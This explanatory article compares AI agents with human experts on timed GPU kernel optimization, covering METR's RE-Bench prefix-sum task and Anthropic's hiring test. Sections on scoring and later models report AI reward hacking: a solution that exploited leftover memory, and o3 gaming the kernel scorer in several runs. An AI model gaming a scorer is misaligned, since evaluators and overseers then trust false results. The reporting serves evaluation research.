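# AI Agents Versus Human Experts on Time-Limited Kernel Optimization

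## What kernel optimization is and how a timed comparison works

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a sum or a matrix product, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. Kernel optimization means rewriting that program to produce the same output in less time. It takes specialist knowledge of the hardware, and until recently people did it with some help from compilers. Language models that can write and run code now do it too. A few organisations have given people and models the same slow kernel and a limited number of hours, to see who can make it faster. The best-known cases are a task in RE-Bench, a test suite from the research organisation METR, and a hiring test at the AI company Anthropic.

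Training or running a neural network means executing kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel reduces the GPU hours needed for the same work. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from early 2025, roughly estimates that optimized kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more worldwide. Developers can also use the savings for a larger model. METR thinks a leading AI company probably puts about five engineer-years into speeding up inference (the running of a trained model) for each new model architecture. An agent that did even part of that work for tens of dollars would be valuable.

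### Why moving data takes most of the time

A GPU is fast because it does many small operations at once. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the company's CUDA software guide, explains that launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different pieces of data. Threads come in groups called thread blocks, and each block runs on one of the chip's many processors.

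A GPU's main memory, which NVIDIA calls global memory, is large and accessible to every processor, but slow. Shared memory is a small scratch space on the chip itself, next to each processor, that the threads of a block can read and write very quickly. The A100, the standard example in NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, has 108 processors and 80 GB of main memory. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture* lists 164 KB of shared memory for each of its processors, or about 18 MB for the whole chip. A large array therefore has to be stored in main memory and brought onto the chip in pieces.

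The performance guide has a simple model of what this costs. If the chip can fetch data for some threads while it does arithmetic for others, then

runtime = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic rate).

Memory bandwidth or arithmetic can limit a kernel's speed, depending on how many operations the kernel does per byte moved, a ratio called its arithmetic intensity. NVIDIA's older V100 chip can do 125 trillion half-precision operations a second in its matrix units and move about 900 GB a second from main memory, or roughly 139 operations per byte. A kernel with a lower ratio is limited by memory bandwidth. By NVIDIA's figures, a large matrix product on a batch of 512 inputs does 315 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits it. The same product on a single input does 1. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in a layer, does fewer than 10, and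 ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does 0.25.

For everything on that list except the large matrix product, doing the arithmetic faster is close to pointless. The gains come from moving fewer bytes. If one kernel writes an intermediate result to main memory and the next kernel reads it straight back, an engineer can fuse the two into a single kernel and skip the round trip. (The model is only a first approximation. A job too small to occupy the whole chip is slow for a different reason, which is that most of the processors sit idle.)

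### A running total, computed two ways

A prefix sum replaces each number in a list with the total of all the numbers up to that point. Sorting and many other algorithms use it, and it is a good example because it looks as if it must be computed in order. Harris, Sengupta and Owens, in *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*, use the list 3, 1, 7, 0, 4, 1, 6, 3. Their version leaves the current number out of each total; the version below includes it.

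The serial method keeps one running total. It starts at 3, adds 1 to get 4, adds 7 to get 11, adds 0 and stays at 11, and then goes on to 15, 16, 22 and 25. That is seven additions, and none can start before the previous one has finished. On a GPU, one thread would do all the work while the others did nothing.

The parallel method cuts the list into blocks, here four blocks of two numbers each.

| Step | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
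| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 3, 1 | 7, 0 | 4, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Running total inside the block | 3, 4 | 7, 7 | 4, 5 | 6, 9 |
| Total of the block | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Carried in from earlier blocks | 0 | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| Final result | 3, 4 | 11, 11 | 15, 16 | 22, 25 |

All four blocks can work out their inner totals at the same time. The carried amounts are a running total of the block totals 4, 7 and 5. Once these are ready, every block adds its carried amount to its own numbers, also at the same time. This takes twelve additions instead of seven, but no more than four of them have to happen one after another.

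Real blocks hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the threads inside a block need a parallel method too. The obvious method works in rounds. In the first round, each number is added to the one on its right. In the second, each result is added to the one two places to its right, then four places, and so on. Eight numbers take three rounds and 17 additions, while 1,024 numbers take 9,217 additions. Harris and colleagues cut that to 2,046 by combining the numbers up and then back down a tree. Memory access initially slowed their method, because shared memory is divided into banks and threads using different addresses in the same bank have to queue. On the chips of the time, the queue could be 16 threads long, so they added padding to space out the data. Their final version ran up to 20 times faster than a serial version on a fast ordinary processor.

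Most of the time still goes to reading and writing main memory, not to the additions. Merrill and Garland (2016) count these reads and writes in *Single-pass Parallel Prefix Scan with Decoupled Look-back*. A list of n numbers needs at least n reads and n writes, or 2n in all. The method in the table, in its simplest form on a long list, needs about 4n, because each block writes out its inner totals and later reads them back, adds the carried amount and writes them again. A better variant needs about 3n. Its first pass only sums each block and writes almost nothing, and its second pass computes the running totals once the carried amounts are known.

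NVIDIA lists the H100 chip's memory bandwidth as 3 TB a second. At that rate, the minimum time to process a billion four-byte numbers is about 5.3 milliseconds with 4n of memory traffic, 4 milliseconds with 3n and 2.7 milliseconds with 2n. The best method can therefore run in half the time of the simplest one, and an engineer who tuned only the additions would miss that gain.

To get down to 2n, each block must read its numbers once, keep them on the chip, and finish them there. To finish, it needs the total of everything before it, and if it waits for the block in front, the blocks form a queue. Merrill and Garland calculate the effect for an older chip on which passing a total from one processor to another takes 600 clock cycles. With 256 numbers per block, the chip can process only 490 million numbers a second, though its memory could carry 18 billion. In their solution, every block publishes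 its own sum immediately. A later block then looks back over as many published sums as it needs and adds them up itself, which repeats some work but greatly reduces waiting. The resulting kernel runs at close to the speed of a plain copy. It is hard to write correctly, though, because CUDA doesn't generally guarantee the order in which blocks run, and a kernel that waits for a block that hasn't started may wait forever.

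### CUDA, Triton and the working cycle

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, usually in C++. In its traditional style, the programmer writes the code for a single thread and manually arranges how neighbouring threads combine their memory reads, what goes into shared memory, and when threads wait for each other. This gives the programmer fine control but also makes it easy to introduce mistakes.

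Triton is a higher-level language based on Python. Tillet, Kung and Cox (2019) presented the original version in *Triton*, and OpenAI later extended it. A Triton programmer writes code for a whole block of data at a time, and the compiler divides the work among threads. According to OpenAI, the compiler also groups memory reads, manages shared memory and schedules work within each processor, and a matrix product that runs at full speed takes about 25 lines of code. The programmer still has to divide and coordinate work between processors. For a prefix sum, Triton therefore handles much of the detail within a block, but the programmer must still write the hard part, which is carrying totals from block to block.

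In either language, the engineer runs a profiler, a tool that measures how long each part of the program takes, and picks a bottleneck. The engineer then changes the code, checks that the output is still right, times it again, and repeats the cycle. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* describes this cycle in detail, and rival chip maker AMD recommends much the same one.

Testers accept any answer within some tolerance because computers round when they add decimal fractions. The order of the additions affects the last digits, so a prefix sum computed in blocks may not exactly match one computed serially. Timing also requires care, because the CPU that launches a kernel does not wait for it to finish, and a timer used carelessly will stop while the GPU is still working.

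Effective bandwidth, the bytes read and written divided by the runtime, is often more useful than the raw time. If it is already close to the chip's maximum, only a method that moves less data will help.

### Agents, scaffolds and scores

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it, look at the result and revise. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, prompts and memory, and manages any repeated attempts. An agent can go through the same cycle as a human engineer, but how well it does depends a good deal on the scaffold.

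An agent's score depends on its model, scaffold and budget together. METR's kernel study still illustrates this, although the models it tested are long out of date. It used KernelBench, a public set of tasks that each start from a program in the Python library PyTorch and ask for a faster program with the same behaviour. In the original KernelBench results, the best answers from several models together gave an average speedup of only 1.05. METR put three of those models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) into its own scaffold and got 1.81. The scaffold kept eight attempts running at once. Whenever one finished, it picked an earlier version of the program based on speed and started a new attempt from there, for up to 300 attempts per problem with most models. METR credits the gain mainly to the scaffold and better prompts, though it also spent up to about $35, compared with around $1 in the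 original work.

Speedup is the runtime of the starting code divided by the runtime of the improved code, so a kernel that goes from 8 milliseconds to 2 has a speedup of 4. Best-of-k means running k independent attempts and keeping only the best. METR uses the term more loosely, since its later attempts build on earlier ones. If every attempt at a task was slower than the starting code, METR counted the speedup as 1. It then took the geometric mean over tasks, which for speedups of 4 and 1 is 2. Under these rules, a broken or slow attempt does not lower a task's score. That is reasonable for someone who will test every kernel before using it, but the score does not show much about how reliable any one attempt is.

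A speedup also depends on how slow the starting code was. Task authors can correct for this by scoring contestants against a strong reference solution of their own. Suppose the starting code takes 8 milliseconds, the reference solution 2, and a contestant's kernel 4. The contestant has saved 4 of the 6 milliseconds that the reference solution saves, or 67%. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the runtime counts the same, the contestant has made one of two halvings and scores 50%. Both scales are valid, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which one was used.

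### What a comparison has to settle

KernelBench has no human scores, and METR lists this among the reasons a model's result on it is hard to interpret. Adding people to the test requires several decisions, and the results can depend on them.

The choice of human participants probably matters most. A professional GPU kernel writer may already know the look-back trick for prefix sums, while a capable machine-learning researcher who has never used Triton will spend the first hours learning the language. Both could fairly be described as "human experts", yet an agent could beat one and lose badly to the other. Motivation also matters, since a job applicant and a paid volunteer have different reasons to keep working in the last hour.

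The organisers must also decide whether the human experts may use AI. If they may, the contest compares an agent alone with a person using an agent, which is closer to the choice an employer faces. A ban gives a cleaner measure of human skill, but the result may describe a way of working that engineers have already given up. The organisers also have to trust people working from home to follow the ban.

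A comparison also has to hold something equal on both sides, usually clock time. The time budget is the total number of hours a person or agent may spend on a task across all attempts, so eight separate one-hour attempts use up eight hours. A person who works for eight hours straight carries everything learned in the first hour into the last, while an agent's eight independent attempts each start from nothing. Equal spending would make for a very different comparison. METR notes that human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel. At $35 a problem, that would pay for dozens of full agent runs. Matching the number of attempts would also be odd, because a person revises one program continuously and doesn't really make separate attempts.

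The last decision is how to compute the score. The score depends partly on the starting code. KernelBench starts from simple PyTorch code, which METR warns is much easier to improve than a kernel that experts have already tuned. The score also depends on whether each side gets credit for its best version or its final one. An agent scored on the best of k attempts has an advantage unrelated to skill over a person with a single submission. The scorer also has to guard against reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR removed 45 of 250 KernelBench tasks as flawed, some of them because the output hardly depended on the input, so a program could store the answer and skip the computation. It also threw out one suspiciously fast solution, which had apparently requested new memory and received a block that still held the correct answer.

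## METR's controlled experiment with a Triton kernel

In late 2024 METR released RE-Bench (short for Research Engineering Bench), a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, one of which is to make a GPU kernel run faster. METR had people with professional machine-learning experience work on the problems for eight hours at a time, and gave AI agents the same starting code, a nearly identical machine and the same scorer. This account relies on METR's interviews, talks and later posts, not on the paper that introduced RE-Bench. The most detailed of these sources is The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 podcast interview in which Neev Parikh of METR explains the tasks and results to the host, Nathan Labenz.

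METR gave the humans and the agents equal clock time. Parikh says it also considered giving them equal budgets. But a budget would have to cover both GPU time and labour (or tokens, for an agent), and a person and an agent would probably want to split it differently. Testing that separately with dozens of people would have been hard, so METR equalised time instead. In eight hours an agent used an average of 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens, which cost $123. Labenz puts the cost of human labour at about fifteen times that. At equal labour cost, the agents would have had around fifteen full runs for every human one, although each extra run would also have needed its own GPU time.

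### What METR wanted from the tasks

METR looked for problems that resemble the work of companies building the most advanced models and that let a contestant measure progress as a single number. *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a METR talk from about the same time, includes writing a custom kernel among its examples.

METR also wanted a high ceiling, so that even a very good contestant would have room to improve after eight hours. If several people reached the maximum score, METR couldn't tell them apart or measure how far a later agent had surpassed them. Kernel optimization suits this aim quite well. Memory bandwidth sets a lower limit on the runtime of a kernel such as a prefix sum, but the last steps towards that limit are usually the hardest.

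METR also wanted competent contestants to score above zero fairly soon, because testers learn very little from a table full of zeros. Parikh says METR therefore set up the tasks to include some improvements that aren't very hard to find. As a result, equal steps in the score are not equally difficult. Going from 0 to 0.2 is much easier than going from 0.8 to 1, so a contestant with half of someone else's score is further behind than it appears.

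The tasks in RE-Bench also had to be practical to run, so each one needs six GPUs or fewer.

The last aim was to keep models from succeeding with memorized answers. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, so a model may reproduce a good solution that appears on many web pages. According to *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR often added a twist to a familiar problem so that the standard tutorial wouldn't solve it. In the talk's example, the contestant must build a language model without using division or exponentiation.

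It is less clear how well the kernel task meets this aim. Prefix sums are a textbook subject, and Merrill and Garland published their look-back method eight years before RE-Bench came out. METR doesn't explain in its interviews or later posts what twist the kernel task has. But a contestant who knows the method still has to get it working in Triton, where the programmer must handle coordination between blocks. The human contestants could also look things up, which reduces any advantage an agent gets from having read the literature, though this takes time. Parikh says people usually did some research in the first hour or two. Agents had internet access too, as far as he recalls, but hardly ever used it to read documentation.

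### The people who took part

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which repeats the RE-Bench method to test a newer model, gives the figures for the human sample. Across all of RE-Bench, 61 people made 71 eight-hour attempts. METR recruited them through its staff's professional networks, from applicants for a research job at METR, and by contacting graduate students. It matched people to tasks by expertise.

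METR does not say there how many of the 71 attempts were on the kernel task. A reasonable guess is about ten, which assumes the attempts were spread evenly over the seven tasks.

According to Parikh, the job applicants had already passed earlier rounds of METR's hiring process, and the graduate students came from top PhD programmes. Many of the others had no PhD, which Parikh doesn't consider a weakness, since leading AI companies employ many excellent engineers without one. The best performers generally came from METR's professional contacts, some of whom had worked at leading AI companies. Most people attempted a single task, usually in one stretch.

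The sample seems strong for machine learning in general, but none of its three sources is a pool of kernel engineers. METR presumably matched people with some GPU experience to the kernel task. Parikh says that anyone who has spent a lot of time writing high-performance GPU code would probably be a good fit, but he doesn't say how many participants had that experience or how many had used Triton before. This is a serious gap because Triton itself takes hours to learn.

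METR asked participants to get a good score within two hours and then the best score they could by the eighth hour. It now lists these instructions among the study's limitations because the two goals conflict. A participant who wants a good result at two hours will patch the existing code, but one thinking only of the eighth hour might discard it and start on a better method. This could matter a good deal for a kernel, since an engineer who spends the first two hours tuning a method that needs 4n memory accesses has less time to write one that needs 2n.

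The participants had a financial incentive to score well. They could also use language models, which METR did not allow in the human trials for its more general test suite. The experiment therefore compares an agent working alone with a person who has a browser and a 2024 chatbot. METR did not record the sessions and has only the scores that participants logged and some notes on their ideas, so nobody can tell how much of the human kernels came from a chatbot.

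### The kernel task and its scorer

METR gave the contestant a function to compute on a GPU and a slow, simple program that computes it correctly. The contestant had to write a faster version. Parikh doesn't name the function in the interview, but the code in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that it is a prefix sum.

Contestants could use CUDA, Triton, or anything else that ran on the machine. Parikh expected the best solution to be in Triton, and METR's own reference solution used it. The best human kernel and the best AI kernel were both written in Triton.

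The scorer first checked that a kernel was correct by comparing its output with a known right answer, then measured how long the kernel took to run. People and agents could both run the scorer during the attempt to see how well they were doing. This suits the way kernel engineers usually work. It also makes best-of-k a legitimate strategy, because an agent with several finished kernels can find out which is fastest without help.

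METR converted the runtime into a score where 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means a kernel as fast as the reference solution, which the task's author wrote. According to Parikh, RE-Bench task authors knew their subjects fairly well, read up on the best techniques, and worked on their solutions for a few days or perhaps a week. A score of 1 is therefore a demanding target for someone with eight hours, though very skilled people sometimes exceeded it on some of the tasks.

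How the scorer fills in the values between and beyond these two points is uncertain. Labenz suggested a straight line, on which half of the reference solution's time saving earns 0.5, and Parikh answered only that this was about right. The choice affects how much room there is at the top. Suppose again that the starting code takes 8 milliseconds and the reference solution 2. (These are invented numbers.)

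| Runtime of the kernel | Score on a straight line | Score on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 ms | 0 | 0 |
| 4 ms | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 1 ms | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 ms | 1.25 | 2 |

On a linear scale, no kernel can score more than 1.33, the score for a runtime of zero. A contestant whose kernel runs twice as fast as the reference solution scores 0.17 above it, a difference most people would overlook on a chart. On the logarithmic scale, the same speedup adds 0.5. Both scales rank the contestants in the same order, but the choice of scale changes the average scores of people and agents.

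The chip also matters in principle, because an H100 differs from an older A100 in ways that a specialist can exploit. Parikh agrees that the best possible kernel would probably take the chip's generation into account, but as far as he knows, none of the solutions did this to any serious extent. He suspected that the necessary details about the H100 were private, though he admitted he might be wrong. NVIDIA does publish a tuning guide for that generation of chips, so at least some of the information was public.

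### The fastest kernel came from an agent

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that METR had first evaluated in September 2024, scored higher on the kernel task than every human attempt and every other agent. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR found the kernel "actually a very good solution", and that the humans had struggled with this task. The result stands out because the same generation of agents did worse than the median human expert across the whole suite when both had eight hours.

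Parikh also says that the winning kernel was well short of the theoretical best. After the experiment, a colleague at METR studied the solutions from people and o1-preview, and the team combined ideas from them into an even faster kernel. This suggests that some of the slower kernels contained useful ideas that the fastest one lacked. It also shows that a person with more time and good examples to study can help improve on the winning kernel.

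The interview contains no runtimes, so it does not show whether o1-preview won by 2% or by a factor of two, or whether its kernel also beat the reference solution. Parikh also does not give the average score of o1-preview's runs on this task, which matters because an agent can produce the best kernel in one run and poor kernels in most others.

METR tried two scaffolds with its agents. The o1-preview model did much better in AIDE, an open-source scaffold that searches through a tree of solutions, than in Modular, METR's own simpler scaffold. AIDE works by editing a single Python file. Parikh guesses, without much confidence, that this helped o1-preview, which tended to behave as if it were answering a question and was not very good at acting as an agent. A Triton kernel fits easily into one Python file, so AIDE's single-file limit would have mattered little here.

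o1-preview also did best with separate two-hour runs. If one of these runs produced the winning kernel, the model needed a quarter of the time each person had.

But the agents also had more chances. METR ran each agent repeatedly, while nearly every human attempt came from a different person working once. Suppose that agents and people were equally good, so that any one attempt was as likely as any other to be the fastest. With m agent runs and n human attempts, the probability that the overall record goes to an agent is then

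m ÷ (m + n).

METR hasn't said in its interviews or later posts how many times o1-preview tried the kernel. It later ran a different model, o3, 24 times on the task. If agents and people were equally good, an agent would hold the record 71% of the time with 24 agent runs against ten human attempts. The record alone is therefore rather weak evidence that o1-preview was the stronger kernel writer. It is better evidence that someone willing to pay for many runs and keep the best one could get a kernel that none of METR's participants managed to write in a day.

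### What one task with about ten people can show

Because the sample was small, o1-preview could have beaten everyone in it even if many comparable experts could write a faster kernel in eight hours. Let p be the share who could. If METR picked n experts at random, the chance that none of them would beat the agent is (1 − p)^n. With ten experts and p at 26%, that chance is about 5%, so the result is only just surprising if a quarter of such experts could have won. With six experts, p would have to be almost 40% for the result to be equally surprising.

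This calculation treats the participants as a random sample of all kernel experts, which Parikh acknowledges they weren't. METR had no access to some of the best engineers at leading AI companies, or to someone like a very talented GPU engineer at NVIDIA who isn't well known outside the company. Parikh thinks the best human performance is probably better than what METR measured, maybe substantially. He expects the agents would rank lower if METR could add those people to the sample.

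He was talking about RE-Bench in general, but I would expect the point to apply to kernels with particular force.

Many good machine-learning researchers have fine-tuned a language model or studied how models scale. Far fewer have written fast kernels professionally, and those who have are in demand at the companies METR couldn't recruit from. Parikh's remark that the humans struggled could mean that the task is hard even for specialists, or that METR had few specialists. He gives no evidence to show which explanation is right.

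Some features of the experiment may instead have lowered the agents' scores. METR says it made only a limited effort to find good scaffolds and prompts, and expected better ones to raise the scores considerably. Each run also started from scratch, even when an earlier run had found a useful idea, which Parikh calls inefficient. In METR's later work on KernelBench, new attempts built on earlier programs.

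RE-Bench includes only one kernel task, so its results can't show whether o1-preview was good at kernel optimization in general or only at this problem. A prefix sum is short, its inputs and outputs are simple, and its main difficulty lies in moving data and coordinating blocks. An engineer at an AI company may instead have to speed up an attention layer inside a large codebase, support several kinds of chip, and write code that colleagues can maintain. METR built RE-Bench to cover a range of problems partly to avoid judging models on one narrow skill. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, the speaker worries about a test that would trigger expensive safety measures merely because models were very good at one narrow thing.

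### Later models on the same task

The agents in the 2024 experiment are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. METR has since tested newer models, and as of May 2026 the latest entry in its *Evaluation reports* was a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR also changed how it reports results, which made it harder to track results on the kernel task separately.

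In early 2025 METR still compared models by their RE-Bench results, though it had dropped one of the seven tasks because a lucky guess could win it. By June it was combining RE-Bench with two other test suites to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. This combined estimate is useful for tracking general progress, but it can't show whether an agent writes faster kernels than METR's human experts did, because it doesn't separate gains on kernels from gains on other tasks.

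Even a separate RE-Bench average is based on very few tasks. In April 2025 METR evaluated o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, and readers wondered why it did poorly on RE-Bench while setting a record for time horizon. In the forum thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a commenter replied that the RE-Bench result covered just five tasks and advised against concluding much from it.

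METR's report on o3 also charted the scores for each task. One reader of the chart thought o4-mini, a smaller model METR tested alongside o3, had improved significantly, but only because of the kernel task.

METR found reward hacking in 6 of the 24 runs by an early version of o3 on the kernel task. OpenAI (2025) summarises METR's evaluation in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, and reports 5 successful cases in 24 runs. The two counts are compatible if one of the six attempts failed.

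METR regularly checks for successful cheating by AI agents and excludes the cases it detects from its reported capability results, though it says it may miss some. It knows of only one person who did anything comparable while attempting its tasks. METR adds that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that it sees this on rare occasions.

How METR treats these runs can noticeably change a model's score. If it removes 5 of 24 runs, the average comes from the other 19. If it counts the five as zeros, as OpenAI says it did when estimating o3's time horizon, the average falls by about a fifth. Under best-of-k, a missed case distorts the score much more, since one false runtime close to zero would beat every legitimate kernel and become the agent's score. The o1-preview record from 2024 was probably not affected, because the task's author read that kernel and wrote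 comments on how it works, and METR's team then drew on it for their own faster version.

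## Anthropic's hiring test, taken by applicants and by Claude

Anthropic uses a timed test to hire performance engineers, who make its models train and run faster. Applicants get a few hours to speed up a slow program, and Anthropic also gives the test to new versions of its model, Claude. More than 1,000 people have taken it, compared with probably about ten for METR's kernel task. The main source is *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, a January 2026 post by Tristan Hume, the engineer who wrote the test.

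Hume designed the test in two weeks, after a recruiting post on Twitter in November 2023 brought in more promising people than Anthropic could interview. He wanted a problem that didn't depend on a single insight, that even strong applicants wouldn't finish, and that required no knowledge of deep learning. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume explicitly allowed AI on this one. The time limit was four hours at first and later two.

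### The simulated chip

The applicants' code runs on an imaginary chip that Hume simulated in Python and modelled loosely on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The score is the number of clock cycles the chip needs, so lower is better. The simulator counts cycles exactly, so the scores are free of the timing noise of a real GPU.

The kernel moves many items, each carrying a number, down a binary tree in parallel. According to Mintlify's guide to the code, at each step the kernel reads the value at an item's current node, uses a hash function to scramble that value and the item's number into a new number, and sends the item left or right depending on whether the result is odd or even. An item that runs off the bottom goes back to the top. The standard test has 256 items and 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps. The slowest version of the starting code takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step.

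Most of the chip sits idle while that code runs. According to *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026), the chip can do up to 23 operations per cycle, each in its own slot: 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, 6 vector operations, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores and 1 flow operation, such as choosing between two values. The program must specify in advance which instructions run together, a design called VLIW (very long instruction word), whereas many processors determine this while running. Instruction packing means filling as many slots as possible in every cycle.

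A vector operation does the same arithmetic on eight numbers at once, so the kernel can hash eight items with the instructions it would otherwise need for one. The chip also has a scratchpad, a memory much like shared memory on a GPU. An ordinary processor caches recently used data automatically, but here the code has to copy values into the scratchpad and keep them there.

Vectors help with the hashing but not with reading the tree. Eight items are often at eight different nodes, and fetching eight scattered values takes eight separate loads. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post from early 2026, calculates that 4,096 lookups take 2,048 cycles at two loads per cycle, however well the programmer packs everything else. This figure is not a hard lower limit on the runtime, however.

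### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost any human had in four hours.

The problem still had plenty of depth left, so Hume started a second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. Applicants now began with code that took 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the original. He also added features to the machine and removed the part about spreading work over several cores, which Opus 4 had already solved. The time limit fell from four hours to two because the longer test was hard to schedule and was delaying hiring by weeks, not because of AI.

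Starting where an earlier Claude got stuck should favour people, but the shorter limit probably hurts them, since Hume says they typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem.

The second version lasted several months. Hume then watched a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in Claude Code for two hours. The model removed the first bottlenecks, made the usual small optimizations and reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded that memory bandwidth ruled out anything much faster. Hume says most people conclude the same. He told the model what cycle count was possible, and after some thought it found a way around the limit. After two hours, its score matched the best any person had achieved in that time.

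The trick, which Hume doesn't reveal, was probably the one in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*. It works because there are few nodes near the top of the tree. All the items start at the root, so the program can load that value once and use it for all of them. In the next round, an item can be at only two nodes. The program keeps both values in the scratchpad and picks the right one using the odd-or-even result it already has, so it needs no new load. Four levels down, there are 16 possible nodes and the choice takes 15 selections, so the method soon stops being worthwhile. The blog post estimates that it can usefully replace more than 280 of the kernel's 512 eight-item lookups. The remaining lookups, fewer than 232, need at most 928 cycles of loading, compared with 2,048 for all 512.

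The selections also take up slots, however. The programmer has to balance loads, arithmetic and flow operations across the whole program and in almost every cycle, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* describes this as the real difficulty of the test.

Hume's hint contained little information beyond the fact that a better answer existed, but it mattered a lot because someone who believes they have reached the limit has no reason to keep looking. Hume doesn't say that any applicant got the same help. The Claude Code session is therefore evidence of what Opus 4.5 could do in two hours with one useful sentence from the test's author. Hume then confirmed the result in Anthropic's internal test-time compute harness, a scaffold that uses much more computation on each problem, where the model beat the best two-hour human score and kept improving with more time. He doesn't mention any hints in those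 runs.

### The published cycle counts

In January 2026 Anthropic released a version of the test for anyone to try. The notes published with the code (Anthropic, 2026) give the results of Anthropic's own models. All of these runs began from the 18,532-cycle program.

| Cycles | Model | Time | Scaffold | Speedup from 18,532 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | Test-time compute harness | 8.6 |
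| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | One casual session | Claude Code | 10.4 |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | Test-time compute harness | 11.7 |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | Test-time compute | 12.0 |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | Test-time compute harness | 12.5 |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours | Improved harness | 13.6 |

The best two-hour human score was close to 1,790. Anthropic gives no exact figure.

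Some reported speedups are much larger. On the day of the release, trirpi, an engineer who works on AI kernels, credited Opus 4.5 with a 99-fold speedup. That figure is the ratio of the 147,734 cycles taken by the program in the public version to the model's 1,487, but the model started from code that was already eight times faster than that program.

Opus 4 never got below 2,048 cycles, even with many hours. Every later result in the table is below that number. This fits the idea that the tree lookups held Opus 4 back, although Anthropic doesn't confirm it.

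A footnote in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* explains that the model made several attempts in parallel and that the method selected among them. The "2 hours" beside the 1,579 result is therefore clock time, and the total across all attempts was longer. An applicant gets two hours and only one attempt, while Anthropic doesn't say how many the model made.

### What the human score represents

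The best two-hour score came from a person who, according to Hume, used Claude 4 heavily and steered it. Opus 4.5 therefore matched a skilled person helped by an older Claude model. Anthropic hasn't published the best score by an applicant working without AI, so the result doesn't show how well a person could do alone.

The two-hour record also comes from a pool of well under 1,000 people. Hume says about 1,000 applicants took the test in roughly its first year and a half, and most of that time came before the switch to two hours. If applicants kept arriving at the same rate, a few hundred may have taken the two-hour version before Opus 4.5 matched the best of them.

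This result is stronger in one respect than o1-preview's record on METR's kernel task, because a single session equalled the best of a much larger group, a few hundred people. If 200 people had taken the test, a model no better than a typical applicant would have had only a 1 in 201 chance of ranking first. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, even if Hume's hint accounts for part of the score.

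But applicants aren't a sample of experts. Hume chose a problem that people with good fundamentals could tackle without specialist knowledge, and several of Anthropic's best engineers took the test straight after their undergraduate degrees. Senior kernel engineers who are happy in their jobs had no reason to apply. Opus 4 beat almost all of the applicants in four hours, which is a much weaker result than beating almost all professional kernel engineers.

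Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It wrote the test, ran the model, picked the scaffold and reported the result in an advertisement for the model. No outsider has seen the distribution of human scores. But Hume needed a test on which people could still beat Claude, and his post describes at length how he ended up without one. He also reports that humans remain ahead when they have unlimited time, which doesn't help Anthropic promote Claude. The released task lets outsiders check Claude's results, but not the human results.

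Some evidence suggests the test measures relevant skill. One early applicant scored far above everyone else, and soon after joining he found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. But this is one anecdote, and Anthropic hasn't published figures on how well scores predict performance at work. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* calls the test an acceptable stand-in for real compiler work but lists several simplifications: every instruction finishes in one cycle, there are no caches, and the program has no branches. It also favors treating the test as a challenge with unlimited time rather than a two-hour exam.

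### Two statements about unlimited time

Anthropic has published two statements that seem to contradict each other. In its launch announcement for Opus 4.5, it claimed that the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had within the two-hour limit. It added in a footnote that without a time limit, the model in Claude Code matched the best-ever human candidate. VentureBeat repeated this, and a reader could easily conclude that people no longer led at any time limit.

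Two months later, Hume wrote that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with extensive test-time compute. According to the notes released with the code, the best human performance is also well below 1,363 cycles, though Anthropic declines to say by how much.

The cycle counts suggest how both can be true. Hume describes Claude Code's result of 1,790 cycles as roughly equal to the best human performance *in two hours*, and the footnote very probably refers to the same comparison. If so, "without a time limit" applied only to the model, and the "best-ever human candidate" was the best person under the exam's time limit. The claim in the main text is based on the harness, which reached 1,579 cycles in two hours, about 12% fewer than the best applicant.

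Hume's later statement concerns people who had no time limit either. Many applicants enjoyed the original test enough to continue past four hours, and their strongest submissions included small but complete compilers that packed instructions automatically. The launch announcement did not compare Opus 4.5 with that work. A new human record set between the two statements could also explain the difference, but nothing in Hume's post suggests there was one.

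So at the beginning of 2026 Claude was ahead under the exam's clock, and the best person was ahead without one.

### Later models on the released test

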